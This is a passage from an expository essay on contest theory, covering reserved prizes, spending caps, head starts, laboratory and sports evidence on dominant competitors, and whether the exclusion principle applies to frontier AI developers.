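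Reserving a share of the prize just below the critical one produces more total effort than full exclusion. With slightly under 47 percent of the prize reserved, Dahm's formulas give an average effort of 9.0 for the leader and 5.6 for each rival, or 20.2 in total. Without a reserved prize, the total is at most 12.27.

When the three are level, no contestant gains on average, so total effort equals what the prizes are worth to those who win them. The same is true under full exclusion, but the whole prize then goes to someone who values it at 16. Under partial exclusion, the leader wins the open part 56 percent of the time and values it at 16, while a rival values it at only 8.5. Full exclusion therefore produces less effort, because it loses the extra value the leader places on winning.

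The organiser should stay a little below the critical share, because exactly at that share there is a continuum of equilibria, including one in which the leader never competes. Going above it lowers effort by about 4 units in this example, to the 16 that exclusion would have brought. Dahm finds that almost any reserved prize is better than none, so the organiser can gain without knowing the contestants' abilities precisely.

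Partial exclusion can leave a field that skips someone in the ranking, whereas the best shortlist in the 1993 model consists of neighbours. If a fourth contestant is only slightly more able than the two weak ones, that contestant drops out under the right reserved prize while the leader stays in.

These calculations assume that the weaker contestants are equally able and that the highest effort always wins. Dahm reports that in a Tullock contest a reserved prize raises effort only when the gap in ability is neither very small nor very large.

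### A spending cap on everyone

In 1998, Che and Gale showed in *Caps on Political Lobbying* that limits on campaign contributions, which are meant to reduce the money in politics, can increase it in an all-pay auction.

Suppose a prize is worth 30 to one lobbyist and 16 to a weaker rival. Without a cap, the stronger lobbyist could win for certain by bidding just over 16, which makes the weaker one bid cautiously. Now suppose nobody may spend more than 7.9. If both bid 7.9, they tie and each has an even chance of winning. That chance is worth 15 to the stronger lobbyist and 8 to the weaker one, so even the weaker one gains slightly by bidding the maximum. Anyone who bids less against a rival at the cap loses for certain. Both therefore bid 7.9, and the politician collects 15.8 instead of 12.27.

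The cap applies equally to both lobbyists, but only the stronger one loses an advantage. The stronger lobbyist spends about as much as before, while the weaker one's spending rises from 4.27 to 7.9. Slowing the stronger lobbyist until the two are evenly matched has almost the same effect.

Only caps in a fairly narrow range, between 6.13 and 8, raise the total. Below 6.13, both lobbyists spend the maximum, but together they spend less than they would without a cap. Between 8 and 16, a cap changes the pattern of bids but leaves the average total at 12.27. Under a cap of 12, for instance, the stronger lobbyist bids between 0 and 8 half the time and exactly 12 the other half, which still averages 8.

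With a third lobbyist, a tight cap can again raise total spending. If the lobbyists' strengths are 30, 16 and 15, a one-in-three chance of winning is worth 5 to the weakest. Che and Gale's conditions imply that the weakest lobbyist therefore stays out under a cap of 6, and the other two spend a total of 12. Under a cap of 4.9, all three bid the maximum and the total rises to 14.7.

Che and Gale suggest that limits on individual research spending could likewise increase total spending and bring an innovation sooner. But they also point out that the cap makes the prize more likely to go to the contestant who values it less, since the stronger one now wins only half the time.

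Real spending on congressional campaigns doubled between 1976 and 1992, after the United States introduced contribution limits. Che and Gale consider this consistent with their prediction but not proof of it, because other things also changed and contributors had ways around the limits.

### How ties and preferences change the effect

Under an effective cap, both lobbyists often bid the maximum, so the rule for ties matters a lot. Szech (2015), in *Tie-breaks and bid-caps in all-pay auctions*, shows that Che and Gale's result reverses if the stronger lobbyist wins every tie. The stronger lobbyist can then secure the prize by bidding the cap, so the weaker one stays out more often and total spending falls for any cap below 16.

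If ties favour the weaker lobbyist, a cap can raise far more than Che and Gale found. With strengths of 30 and 16, the best combination is a cap of 10.4 and a rule that gives the weaker lobbyist about 65 percent of ties. Both then bid the cap, and the total is 20.9.

A cap on the leader alone has a similar effect. Szech notes that Hart studied different caps for different bidders and found that the best pair leads to essentially the same bids as a cap equal to the weaker bidder's strength, with ties going to that bidder. If the leader may bid only up to just under 16 and the runner-up is free to bid more, the leader's average bid remains 8. In the 47 percent of cases in which the runner-up would otherwise stay out, it now bids 16, which the leader is not allowed to match. Total effort rises from 12.27 to 19.7, more than either removal or parity would produce, even though the leader would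 never have wanted to bid more than slightly above the cap.

Pastine and Pastine (2009), in *Politician preferences, law-abiding lobbyists and caps on political contributions*, question the assumption that the politician doesn't care who wins. In their model, the politician values one side's policy more than the other's by some amount of money, and the other side must outbid the favoured side by more than that amount to win. The favoured lobbyist can be certain of winning while spending less than the cap, so the cap constrains only its opponent. Tightening a cap that already binds therefore always lowers total contributions, however slight the preference.

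In the earlier example, a cap of 8 produces total spending of about 16 when the politician is indifferent between the lobbyists. With a preference worth just 1, the same cap reduces spending. It lowers the average total from 13.3 to 7.9 if the politician prefers the weaker lobbyist, and from 11.3 to 6.1 if the politician prefers the stronger one.

Introducing a cap can still raise contributions if the politician mildly favours the weaker lobbyist, by no more than the gap between the two lobbyists' strengths. With a preference of 1, a cap just under 17 raises the total from 13.3 to 20.2 because it gives the advantage to the weaker lobbyist. The total falls as the cap tightens, and with a cap below about 12 it is lower than with no cap. Che and Gale's perverse effect therefore still occurs, but under looser caps than theirs and only when the politician mildly favours the weaker lobbyist.

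Pastine and Pastine also cite studies of US state elections in which stricter contribution limits tended to go with lower campaign spending, although one study of elections for governor found no significant effect. These results fit their model better than one in which the politician has no preferences, but campaigns also have other sources of money, and states with strict limits may differ in other ways.

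Fang showed that a cap cannot raise total spending in a lottery contest. With strengths of 30 and 16, the leader spends 6.8 and the runner-up 3.6. If a cap holds the leader to 5, the runner-up increases its spending only to 3.9, and the total falls from 10.4 to 8.9. A cap raises spending in the all-pay auction because it stops the leader from guaranteeing a win, which no contestant can do in a lottery.

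### A leader that stops but keeps its progress

A laboratory that stops work still has its results, so rivals would have to surpass them. An AI developer that paused, for instance, would keep its trained models.

*Head Starts in Contests* (Siegel 2011) defines a head start as an advantage that competitors must overcome to have any chance of winning, such as a firm's more advanced technology at the start of a research race. In Siegel's contests, which may have several prizes, all contestants value a prize equally but begin with different head starts. Those with larger head starts win more often while spending less, whereas in the standard all-pay auction stronger contestants spend more.

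Suppose two contestants each have a strength of 16 and one starts 4 units ahead. The one in front averages 4.5 units of effort and wins 53 percent of the time, while the other averages 7.5. Their total effort is 12, compared with 16 if they had started level. Each unit of head start lowers total effort by one unit, because the contestant in front can rely on past work instead of doing new work.

If the leader stops for the rest of the contest, its rivals must beat the progress it has already made. This works like a minimum bid, except that the leader wins the prize if nobody beats it. The next table shows total effort from the start of the pause, with strengths of 30, 16 and 15. The second column uses Pastine and Pastine's formulas for a judge's preference, which has the same effect as a head start.

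| Leader's existing progress | Total if the leader keeps going | Total if it stops | Runner-up's effort after the stop | Third's effort after the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.27 | 14.53 | 7.50 | 7.03 |
| 5 | 7.63 | 14.58 | 8.33 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 3.73 | 14.74 | 10.83 | 3.91 |
| 14 | 1.13 | 14.94 | 14.03 | 0.91 |
| more than 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An active leader with a large head start discourages its rivals so much that hardly anyone, including the leader, makes an effort. When the leader stops, the rivals have a fixed target instead of an opponent who can respond. Stopping the leader roughly quadruples total effort when the head start is 10, but raises it by only 18 percent when everyone starts level.

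The size of the mark barely changes the total after the stop. But as the mark rises, the runner-up works harder and the third contestant increasingly gives up, so the average highest effort rises from 9.84 with no mark to 11.44 with a mark of 10.

Once the mark exceeds 16, neither rival can profitably beat it, so both give up while the leader is still active. Pausing the leader then changes nothing. A rival's decision depends on how much more effort it needs to pass the leader, so a rival close behind may still try when one that started later does not.

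Seel and Wasser find a similar split among rivals whose strengths are private. In their contest between two people with equal prospects, the head start that maximizes the expected highest effort is about a third of the average value of the prize. The opponent bids more than it would without the head start if its value is among the top 60 percent of possible values, and gives up otherwise. The contestant with the head start never bids more than it would have without one.

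The loss of total effort may be smaller when contestants meet repeatedly. *Head starts in dynamic tournaments?* (Denter and Sisak, 2016) finds that when equally able contestants compete over several periods, a small head start for one of them raises the highest individual effort without reducing the total.

In a lottery contest, by contrast, any progress the absent leader keeps reduces the effort of two active rivals, because the leader's old tickets still count and make each of the rivals' tickets less likely to win. For rivals with strengths of 16 and 15, Franke and colleagues' formulas give a total effort of 7.74 if the leader leaves no tickets behind, 6.20 if it leaves 5 and 3.48 if it leaves 10.

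### When rivals expect the leader back

A pause has a different effect if the leader will return before anyone wins the prize. The rivals' effort during the pause then gives them a head start over the leader, and they have to judge how much it will be worth.

Siegel answers this using each contestant's reach, the highest score it could achieve without making a loss. Here, reach is existing progress plus strength. In a contest for one prize, only the contestant with the greatest reach makes a profit on average. A leader that returns with a strength of 30 and no prior progress has a reach of 30, so a runner-up with a strength of 16 benefits from its progress only if it builds up more than 14 units.

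If the runner-up gains up to 14 units during the pause, the leader makes up the difference on its return. For example, if the runner-up gains 5 units, the leader's average effort after returning rises from 8 to 13, and the leader still wins 73 percent of the time. Each unit beyond 14 is worth only what it costs, so the runner-up never recovers the cost of the first 14. If the leader is certain to return and effort costs the same at every stage, the runner-up does best to do nothing during the pause and compete as usual afterwards. If the leader kept 10 units of its own progress, the runner-up would need more than 24 units to gain anything.

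The result is the same if the returning leader can't see what its rivals have done. All the contestants then in effect choose their efforts at the same time, and total effort is 12.27, as it would be without the pause. So a pause that everyone knows is temporary need not make rivals hurry.

The remaining contestants do hurry if the contest might end while the leader is away. Suppose there is an even chance that someone wins before the leader returns. Progress made during the pause is worth something only if that happens, so the prize's effective value falls from 16 to 8 for the runner-up and from 15 to 7.5 for the third contestant. Their combined effort during the pause averages 7.27, half of what it would be if the leader had left for good. A longer pause or a less believable promise to return raises the chance that the contest ends early, so they behave more as they would after a permanent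 exit.

Rivals may also be unsure of the size of the leader's head start. Seel studies head starts of uncertain size and finds that they affect a contest differently from uncertainty about a contestant's costs or valuation. In the simplest case, the leader is equally likely to have made no progress or to be already out of reach, so effort can again help the rivals win only half the time. Their total effort is 7.27 here too, and all of it is wasted when the leader is out of reach.

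This reasoning assumes that effort costs the same during the pause as after it. If rivals can hire the leader's idle staff cheaply, or win customers who won't return to the leader, they gain more from progress during the pause and have a reason to hurry.

Other contests award a new prize every round, as annual research grants do. If nothing carries over between rounds, a one-round ban on the leader affects only that round. With strengths of 30, 16 and 15, banning the leader from one round in three would raise average effort per round from 12.27 to 13.02.

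Temporary bans can also change how people behave when they are free to compete. In *Temporary exclusion in repeated contests*, Azrieli (2024) models a large group of researchers who apply for grants, where reviewers make mistakes and weak applicants are tempted to apply anyway. Azrieli studies a policy that makes rejected applicants sit out the next round. Some leading management consulting firms have a similar rule that bars rejected job applicants from reapplying for a certain period.

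The ban has two opposing effects. Applicants become more cautious, because they also lose their next chance if they are rejected. But some of their competitors are sitting out, which improves the odds for everyone else and encourages weaker applications. Azrieli proves that when grants are valuable enough, the first effect is stronger and the weakest applications disappear, because the value of the lost chance grows with the size of the grant.

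Long bans have the opposite result. They leave so few people eligible that almost all of them apply and win. Unlike a paused leader, Azrieli's contestants draw a new idea each round, choose only whether to apply, and are banned for failing rather than for being strong. But the longer competitors stay away, for whatever reason, the less the remaining contestants need to do to win.

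## What people do in laboratory contests and in sport

The exclusion principle assumes that the leader randomises its bid, although a bid just above the runner-up's strength would certainly win and earn almost as much. Fehr and Schmid (2018) found that people usually didn't bid this way, and that excluding the leader lowered total effort instead of raising it. The weaker contestants, however, responded to the leader's absence much as the theory predicts.

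### An experiment with students

The 144 participants, all students in Berlin, played 50 rounds of an all-pay auction in 24 groups of six. In each round, the computer divided every group into two contests of three people. It gave one person in each contest a strength of 16, another 15, and the leader either 30 (in 14 of the groups) or 51 (in the other ten). Roles changed at random from round to round, so everyone experienced both strong and weak positions. In about half the contests the computer excluded the leader, and the other two knew this before they bid. Afterwards, everyone saw the winning bid.

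Over all the groups, total bids averaged 18.0 with the leader present and 15.9 without. The predictions were 11.5 and 14.5.

| Contest | Leader's average bid | Runner-up's | Third's | Total | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader of 30 present | 13.74 | 2.36 | 1.71 | 17.81 | 12.27 |
| Leader of 30 excluded | – | 10.39 | 6.49 | 16.88 | 14.53 |
| Leader of 51 present | 15.07 | 2.15 | 1.09 | 18.30 | 10.51 |
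| Leader of 51 excluded | – | 9.09 | 5.45 | 14.54 | 14.53 |

Excluding a leader of 30 lowered total spending by 5 percent, which could easily be chance. Excluding a leader of 51 lowered it by 21 percent, a statistically significant drop. In theory, the totals should have risen by 18 and 38 percent, with the larger gain coming from excluding the stronger leader.

The two rows without a leader describe the same contest, 16 against 15, but their totals differ by 2.3 points, as much as the theory predicts total spending would rise from excluding a leader of 30. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that exclusion didn't raise spending much than that exclusion lowers spending when the leader is only moderately strong.

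### The rivals did what the theory predicts

Taken alone, the remaining rivals' effort would support the theory. With the leader at 30, the runner-up's average bid rose from 2.36 to 10.39 when the leader was absent, and the third contestant's rose from 1.71 to 6.49. Their combined effort rose from 4.1 to 16.9, while the theory predicted a rise from 4.3 to 14.5. With the leader at 51, it rose from 3.2 to 14.5, while the theory predicted a rise from 2.5 to 14.5.

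The details fit the theory less well. When a leader who valued the prize at 30 took part, the runner-up stayed out 72 percent of the time, compared with a predicted 47 percent. In theory the third contestant should never bid, but he or she did so in about a quarter of contests. The two errors roughly cancelled out. Neither was costly, since the two weaker contestants each lost only about one point per round on average, or ten cents if the round counted towards their pay.

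Total effort fell because a leader of 30 had bid 13.7 on average, and the other two contestants together added only 12.8 when the leader was excluded. If the leader had bid the predicted 8, the same increase would have raised total effort by 4.8.

Fehr and Schmid made this calculation themselves, keeping the weaker contestants' actual bids and replacing the leader's with the predicted average. The total with the leader present then comes to 12.1 in the first treatment and 11.3 in the second, well below the 16.9 and 14.5 bid without a leader. The calculation assumes that the weaker contestants would have bid the same against a less aggressive leader. They might well have bid more, but with a leader of 30 they would have had to more than double their bids to reverse the result.

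### Leaders paid to be sure of winning

Leaders bid 1.7 times the predicted amount when their strength was 30 and 1.9 times when it was 51. The excess came from frequent high bids rather than a small increase in every bid. Leaders bid at least 16, the most that winning could be worth to the runner-up, in 63 percent of contests when their strength was 30 and 74 percent when it was 51. Their lower bids were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 16, as the theory predicts, and averaged 8.7 at a strength of 30 and 6.7 at 51.

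Fehr and Schmid call a bid of 16 or more the safe strategy. In theory, a leader who values the prize at 30 can remove a one-in-four chance of losing by bidding just over 16, which barely lowers the leader's average profit.

In practice the safe strategy earned less. Leaders with a strength of 30 averaged 11.0 points when they played safe and 14.9 when they bid below 16. For leaders with a strength of 51, the figures were 30.4 and 35.9. Many safe bidders bid more than they needed to, though usually by no more than a point. Safe bids also lost about 6 percent of the time, because the weaker contestants sometimes bid more than their own strength. A leader with a strength of 30 who bid 17 and lost was down 17 points instead of up 13.

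If everyone else's bids had stayed the same, exclusion would have stopped raising total spending once a leader of 30 played safe in about half of contests, not far below the actual 63 percent. For a leader of 51, the threshold is about 40 percent, compared with an actual 74 percent. So exclusion can still raise total spending when a fair number of leaders are cautious, but not when a large majority are.

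### Why they played safe

The experiment gives little support to the obvious explanation, risk aversion. Before the auctions, the students chose between safe payments and a lottery. Those whose choices were risk-averse played safe slightly more often in the auctions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Such a short test is a noisy measure, so risk aversion may still have played some part.

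If leaders did not think very far ahead, that could explain why they played safe, but not why stronger leaders did so more often. A leader who assumes the others pick any affordable bid at random does best to play safe, whether the leader's strength is 30 or 51. Loss aversion, a special dislike of losing money, can't explain the difference either, because a losing bid of 10 costs 10 whatever the prize was worth.

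Fehr and Schmid find regret more consistent with the pattern. A leader who bids 9 and loses knows that a bid of 16 would have secured the prize, and the missed profit is much larger when the prize is worth 51. The experiment didn't measure regret, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

Participants were also more likely to play safe after seeing a high winning bid. Those who had bid high as weak contestants in the first 20 rounds played safe more often when they later became leaders, perhaps because they expected others to bid as they had. The frequency of safe bidding fell by about 0.3 percentage points per round. Leaders had not reached the equilibrium after 50 rounds, though they might have come closer with much more practice.

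Leaders had little reason to give up playing safe quickly. A leader of 30 who did so gained about 4 points a round. Ten points were worth one euro, and only ten of the 50 rounds counted towards payment, so the gain averaged about 8 cents a round.

### Strengths that changed every round

A result from two sets of numbers might not hold for others. In four earlier sessions with 72 other students, Fehr and Schmid drew new strengths for every round. The weaker contestants had strengths between 11 and 20, and the leader's ranged up to 55. Exclusion should always have raised total effort in one treatment and lowered it in the other.

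Excluding the strongest contestant lowered total effort in both treatments. Total effort fell from 18.5 to 14.0 where the theory predicted a rise, and from 21.6 to 13.6 where it didn't. The theory was right in one respect, since effort fell less in the treatment where exclusion was supposed to help. Leaders bid at or above the runner-up's strength 64 percent of the time in both treatments.

Fehr and Schmid's summary of these sessions states that exclusion failed to pay in about 80 percent of the cases in which it should have. Their detailed results report something slightly different: total bids exceeded the prediction in about 80 percent of contests with the leader present. The total averaged 22.2 in those contests and only 6.5 in the rest. An organiser who kept the leader in would thus have done well most of the time and very badly occasionally.

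Bids exceeded the prediction more often when the leader was far ahead. Fehr and Schmid therefore suggest that exclusion may work best when the leader is not too strong, which is the opposite of the theoretical advice.

### What the students' choices can tell us

The subjects in the experiment were students playing for small sums, and higher stakes could make lobbyists or research directors either more cautious or less. An organisation that competes for large prizes can hire people to work out how much effort it needs, and might not give up a quarter of its profit for peace of mind. But its managers may fear for their jobs if they lose a contest they could have won, and in the experiment the leaders with the most to lose were the most cautious.

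Playing safe also requires knowing what bid is enough to win. The students knew their rivals' strengths exactly, so a leader could see that a bid of 16 would be enough. A firm that can only guess at its rivals' limits has no bid that is certain to win. Fehr and Schmid note that the kind of regret they describe depends on rivals' strengths being public.

The exclusions were imposed, random and short. Leaders therefore couldn't choose to sit out the contests they expected to be hard, which would have biased the comparison. The results also apply as much to a leader's departure as to an organiser's decision to exclude one. But the experiment leaves out responses that take time, such as the remaining contestants building up skills or new ones joining because the leader has gone. Entry can matter. In an experiment by Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010), cited by Fehr and Schmid, an all-pay auction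 attracted mainly able people, while a contest that divided the prize in proportion to performance attracted weaker ones as well.

Fehr and Schmid report that people in other experiments also commonly bid more than the equilibrium predicts, in both all-pay auctions and lottery contests. In all-pay auctions, they note, there are too many bids near zero as well as too many high ones. Evidence that weaker people give up is more mixed. Among the studies they cite of tournaments where participants perform an actual task, one finds that weaker participants try less hard against stronger ones, and three find no such effect.

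### Golf with and without Tiger Woods

Professional athletes compete for larger stakes and have more practice than laboratory subjects, and the stars are sometimes absent. The best-known study is Jennifer Brown's *Quitters Never Win* (2011), about the golfer Tiger Woods, who dominated the PGA Tour in the early 2000s but skipped many of its tournaments. His absences let Brown compare how the same golfers scored on the same courses with and without him in the field.

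Kellogg Insight's *Golf Lessons* (2009), an article from Brown's university about an earlier version of the study, gives the main result for 1999 to 2006. When Woods took part, other players did worse, needing about 0.2 more strokes in the first round and 0.8 more over the four rounds of a tournament. The effect was nearly one stroke per tournament for established players, who qualified automatically. Brown found no effect for the others, most of whom had no realistic chance of winning.

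The published study separates golfers by world ranking. *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?* (Babington, Goerg and Kitchens, 2017) reprints its estimates, which come from about 35,000 first-round scores in 269 tournaments. When Woods played, the highest-ranked golfers, roughly the top 20, scored 0.6 strokes worse in the first round and 1.4 strokes worse over the whole tournament.

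One stroke is a small part of a four-round score of about 280, but it can move a golfer several places and make a large difference in prize money. According to *Tiger Woods' superstar status hobbled the competition* (2011), Brown estimated that Woods would have earned $48.4 million instead of $54.5 million from 1999 to 2006 if his rivals had played as well against him as they did in his absence.

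Brown concluded that the other golfers made less effort because they expected Woods to win. Kellogg Insight reports that the effect vanished when Woods was in a slump, which supports this explanation. Harder courses are an unlikely cause because they would have hurt the weaker golfers as well, and Brown found no sign that players were taking more risks. But when Brown told PGA Tour players about the findings, a few blamed "trying too hard". If they were right, Woods's presence made the others try harder and score worse.

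### Nerves or calculation

An earlier study of Woods's best years suggests nerves as an explanation. In *Dominance, Intimidation, and 'Choking' on the PGA Tour*, Connolly and Rendleman (2008) analysed 64,364 rounds by 253 golfers between 1998 and 2001. They estimated each golfer's normal score at that point in his career, adjusted it for the difficulty of the course that day, and compared his actual score with the result.

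Other golfers scored only 0.05 strokes per round worse when Woods was in the field, a quarter of Brown's early estimate. Those who played in the same group as Woods, however, scored 0.46 strokes worse. This difference is hard to explain by the prize, because everyone in a tournament has to beat Woods to win it, so golfers who had given up hope should have played badly whether or not they were in his group.

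The pattern within tournaments is also odd. In the final round, golfers who played alongside Woods did 1.1 strokes worse than normal if Woods was not in the last group, which contains the tournament leaders. When Woods was in the last group, so that his partner also had a good chance of winning, the loss was 0.4 strokes and statistically indistinguishable from zero. There were only 31 such cases. Connolly and Rendleman also report that Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo, who studied the 2002, 2005 and 2006 seasons, estimated an effect of playing with Woods that had the opposite sign and was not significant.

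### How much of the Woods effect survives

In the data Babington and colleagues compiled, top-ranked golfers scored six strokes worse per tournament when Woods played. But Woods favoured the big events, which tend to have hard courses. Comparing golfers with their own record on the same course, and allowing for the weather and prize money, reduces the gap to about one stroke.

Whether that stroke is more than chance depends on how one treats scores made under the same conditions. A hundred golfers who play the same course on the same day share the same wind, wet grass and hole positions. If the course is unusually difficult that week, all their scores rise together, so they provide much less information than a hundred unrelated scores. Brown's main calculations allowed for streaks in a single golfer's form rather than for these shared conditions, although Brown wrote that allowing for the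 conditions gave similar results. In a 2014 comment, summarised by Babington and colleagues, Connolly and Rendleman showed that the effect did not hold up when they allowed for shared conditions and added tournaments that Brown had left out.

Babington and colleagues then repeated the study with their own data and allowed for both problems at once. In tournaments chosen by Brown's method, top-ranked golfers scored 0.87 strokes worse in the first round with Woods present, and this remained statistically significant. In a larger set of 272 tournaments, the effect was 0.68 strokes and only marginally significant. Over whole tournaments, it was 1.1 to 1.2 strokes, close to Brown's estimate, but with a margin of error of about two strokes in either direction.

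They describe this as little robust evidence of a superstar effect. That description fits the tournament scores but slightly understates the first-round result, which weakened but did not disappear. The larger problem is that all the evidence comes from one man's career.

### Other stars

If the effect is general, it should appear around other dominant athletes. Babington and colleagues looked for it around the golfer Annika Sörenstam and the alpine skiers Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn, who were at least as dominant in their sports. They found no reliable effect on top-ranked rivals for any of the three.

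Maier's absence comes closest to being involuntary, since a motorcycle accident kept him out for the 2002 and 2003 seasons. When he raced in the downhill, top-ranked men skied no differently, but lower-ranked men were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to finish and, if anything, had slower times. The lower-ranked men may have been trying harder, or just skiing more carefully.

These results do not rule out a superstar effect, because many of the estimates are very imprecise. Top-ranked golfers scored about half a stroke better in tournaments with Sörenstam, but the margin of error includes scores a full stroke worse. For Vonn's top-ranked rivals in the downhill, the margin is about seven seconds either way, and hundredths of a second can decide a race. Outside sport, Babington and colleagues cite a study by Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2016), which found that star programmers similarly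 discouraged less skilled ones.

### Why a rival's score does not measure total effort

Even if Brown's estimates are exactly right, they do not confirm the exclusion principle, because they cover only the rivals' performance. The rivals' effort can rise a great deal while total effort falls, as it did in the Berlin experiment. A test of the principle in golf would have to compare the total effort of all players, including Woods, when he plays and when he does not.

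Golf scores can't show whether total effort rises when Tiger Woods misses a tournament. Effort in golf means hours of practice, study of the course and care over each shot, and no one knows how many hours correspond to a stroke. No score represents zero effort either, so we can't tell how much effort is lost when Woods is absent, or how many strokes the other golfers would have to improve by to replace it.

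The prizes also differ from those in the theory. On the PGA Tour, the winner takes 18 percent of the prize money and the runner-up 10.8 percent, and about half of the entrants win some money. A golfer who has no hope of beating Woods still earns more by finishing fifth than tenth. In Platt's model of shared prizes, removing the strongest contestant may no longer raise total effort when the lower prizes are large enough.

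### Favourites in darts

Darts fills one of these gaps, because researchers can follow the favourite as well as the underdog. In *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, Brox and Goller (2024) studied 4,776 professional matches between 2010 and 2020. They measured the average score per three darts early in each game, when both players aim for as many points as possible and neither can hinder the other. The draw assigns opponents largely at random, so the same player meets some opponents of similar ability and others who are much weaker or stronger.

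Underdogs played worse as the gap in ability widened. An increase of one standard deviation in the gap lowered their scores by about 0.75 points, from an average of 98. Favourites played better, but only by about 0.3 points, so the pair's combined performance fell slightly. These results give an organiser who wants the highest single score no reason to look for an even match.

Brox and Goller offer two explanations for the favourites' behaviour. They may play worse under the pressure of a close match, or they may try harder in an unequal one because they would regret losing to someone much weaker. The second explanation resembles what Fehr and Schmid suspected of their safe bidders. In both settings the leader did more as its advantage grew, whereas in the all-pay auction the leader's effort doesn't depend on its own strength.

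The player who throws first in a darts match has a small advantage. When the underdog threw first, the underdog played better and the favourite played no worse. In an auction experiment by Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech (2023), by contrast, helping the weaker contestant had an offsetting effect. According to Brox and Goller, rules that favoured the weaker bidder made that bidder less discouraged, but the stronger one bid less aggressively, which cancelled the benefit.

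Strong players can also affect matches they are not in. Brox and Goller found that favourites played worse when they expected a stronger opponent in the next round, while underdogs' performance did not change. A star's withdrawal from a knockout tournament could therefore lead other favourites to play better in the round before they would have met the star.

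## Does frontier AI development meet the conditions?

No published study appears to apply the exclusion principle to AI developers. Economists have modelled the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, as a contest in which every team pays and only the most competitive take part. Fudenberg and Koh also draw on all-pay auction theory, including Baye and colleagues' 1996 paper. But nobody in this literature seems to have asked whether total effort would rise if the strongest developer left, so the claim that it would is an inference from a theory of lobbying.

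Applying the exclusion principle to frontier AI development requires five premises. One developer must win most of the prize, and the developer that makes the largest effort must usually win. The leader must be well ahead of two rivals who are close to each other. Those rivals must be able to spend more than they do now, and removing the leader must not weaken them.

### One winner or several

The case that AI development has a single winner depends on what AI might become. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that the first true AI will be so powerful that finishing first matters more than almost anything else. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) likewise treats the race to AGI as winner-take-all.

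In the present market, by contrast, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each gained at the others' expense, but all three have gone on selling. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) describes how OpenAI seemed unstoppable until the autumn of 2025, after which Google took some of its consumer market and Anthropic overtook it in revenue from businesses.

The exclusion principle can still hold when losers earn revenue, because contestants compete only for the difference between winning and losing. Gan assumes that each of three labs keeps a business of equal value if no catastrophe occurs, and that the winner also gets a prize worth three times as much, so a loser gets a quarter of what the winner does. In an all-pay auction, a payment that every contestant receives regardless of rank would leave bids unchanged, so removing a dominant leader could still raise total effort.

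The exclusion principle can fail when the value of second place depends on who is competing. In Platt's model of shared prizes, excluding the strong buyer guaranteed each weaker buyer at least what the winner left, so they had less reason to outbid each other. AI developers could be in a similar position. If the leader stopped selling, some of its customers would go to whichever rival came second. The two rivals would compete harder only if first place gained more from the leader's exit than second place did.

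The premise is therefore doubtful for today's market in chatbots and coding tools. It is more plausible for a future system that gives its owner a lasting advantage, but we can't tell from 2026 revenue figures whether such a system is coming or whether developers are spending with it in mind now.

### Effort and luck

The exclusion principle can still hold when luck plays some part in who wins. In the most favourable case, with an overwhelming leader and two equal rivals, it holds if a contestant who puts in twice its opponent's effort wins at least about 70 percent of the time. Nobody has measured this percentage for AI research.

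Some models leave it as an open number. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which concerns two countries, the frontrunner's chance of winning if both hold back is

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. A lead as large as σ gives the frontrunner a 73 percent chance, and a lead three times as large gives it 95 percent. As σ approaches zero, the smallest lead is enough, as in an all-pay auction.

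Gan quantifies the link between effort and winning. Effort here is the share of its computing power, or compute, that a lab devotes to making its models more capable. Doubling the pace of this research takes four times the compute. A lab that devotes 50 percent of its compute to it gets through the critical period of development in 18 months, and one that devotes 25 percent takes 22.1 months. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a lab making twice a rival's effort would beat that rival only 58 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent in a lottery contest. If AI research is that unpredictable, removing the leader should lower total effort.

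These figures are weak evidence, because Gan chose the value of a month's lead so that racing labs would spend half their compute on research. The choice also depends on a guess that the prize makes up half the industry's value. If the prize made up only a quarter, the same method would give a lab that puts in twice its rival's effort a 65 percent chance of winning, still less than it would have in a lottery.

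The race may be more decisive because AI research responds to scale. A developer with more chips can run more experiments and train larger models, and may need fewer lucky ideas. But leadership has changed hands quickly, which suggests a less decisive race. Axios attributes Anthropic's rise to a coding tool that went viral, which sounds more like the result of choosing a product well than of outspending everyone.

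Turnover at the top doesn't prove that luck matters, because contestants in an all-pay auction choose their efforts unpredictably. With strengths of 30, 16 and 15, the second-strongest contestant wins 27 percent of the time. If each generation of models were a separate contest, the winner would change between generations 39 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for two equal contestants. We can't tell these cases apart from a handful of changes. Three different leaders within about a year are harder to explain, because the third contestant in that example never bids. The sequence of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic therefore suggests luck, nearly equal strengths, or strengths that changed along the way.

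### The gaps between developers

Removing the leader raises total effort only if the leader is far enough ahead and the next two contestants are close enough together. Evidence from other industries supports the idea behind this condition. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) cites Aghion and colleagues (2005), who found that competition discourages lagging firms from innovating but encourages closely matched firms to do so.

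Public evidence suggests a close race at the top of AI. Axios reported in April 2026 that OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.5 had quickly ranked among the top models on key benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do), and that its coding model, Codex, had rapidly closed the gap with Anthropic's Claude Code. If OpenAI and Anthropic are equally strong and ahead of everyone else, removing either cannot raise total effort in an all-pay auction. With strengths of 10, 10 and 9, for example, total effort falls from 10 to 8.55 when one of the top two leaves.

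The remaining rivals would still work harder. In that example, their combined effort rises from 5 to 8.55, because the third contestant enters a race it had stayed out of.

A larger lead may exist out of public view. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a delay between when a firm develops a capability internally and when it releases it. With such a delay, two companies whose public models perform equally well may be months apart internally. But rivals who don't know about this lead can't respond to it by spending less, or to its disappearance by spending more.

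### Why benchmark scores are a poor measure of strength

Strength is the ratio of the prize's value to the cost of effort. A benchmark score measures the quality of a model that past effort produced, so it is closer to a past bid, or to a head start in the next contest, than to strength. Two developers can release equally good models even if one has cheaper chips or cares more about winning the next round. A developer can also have the best model this month because it happened to make a large effort last year.

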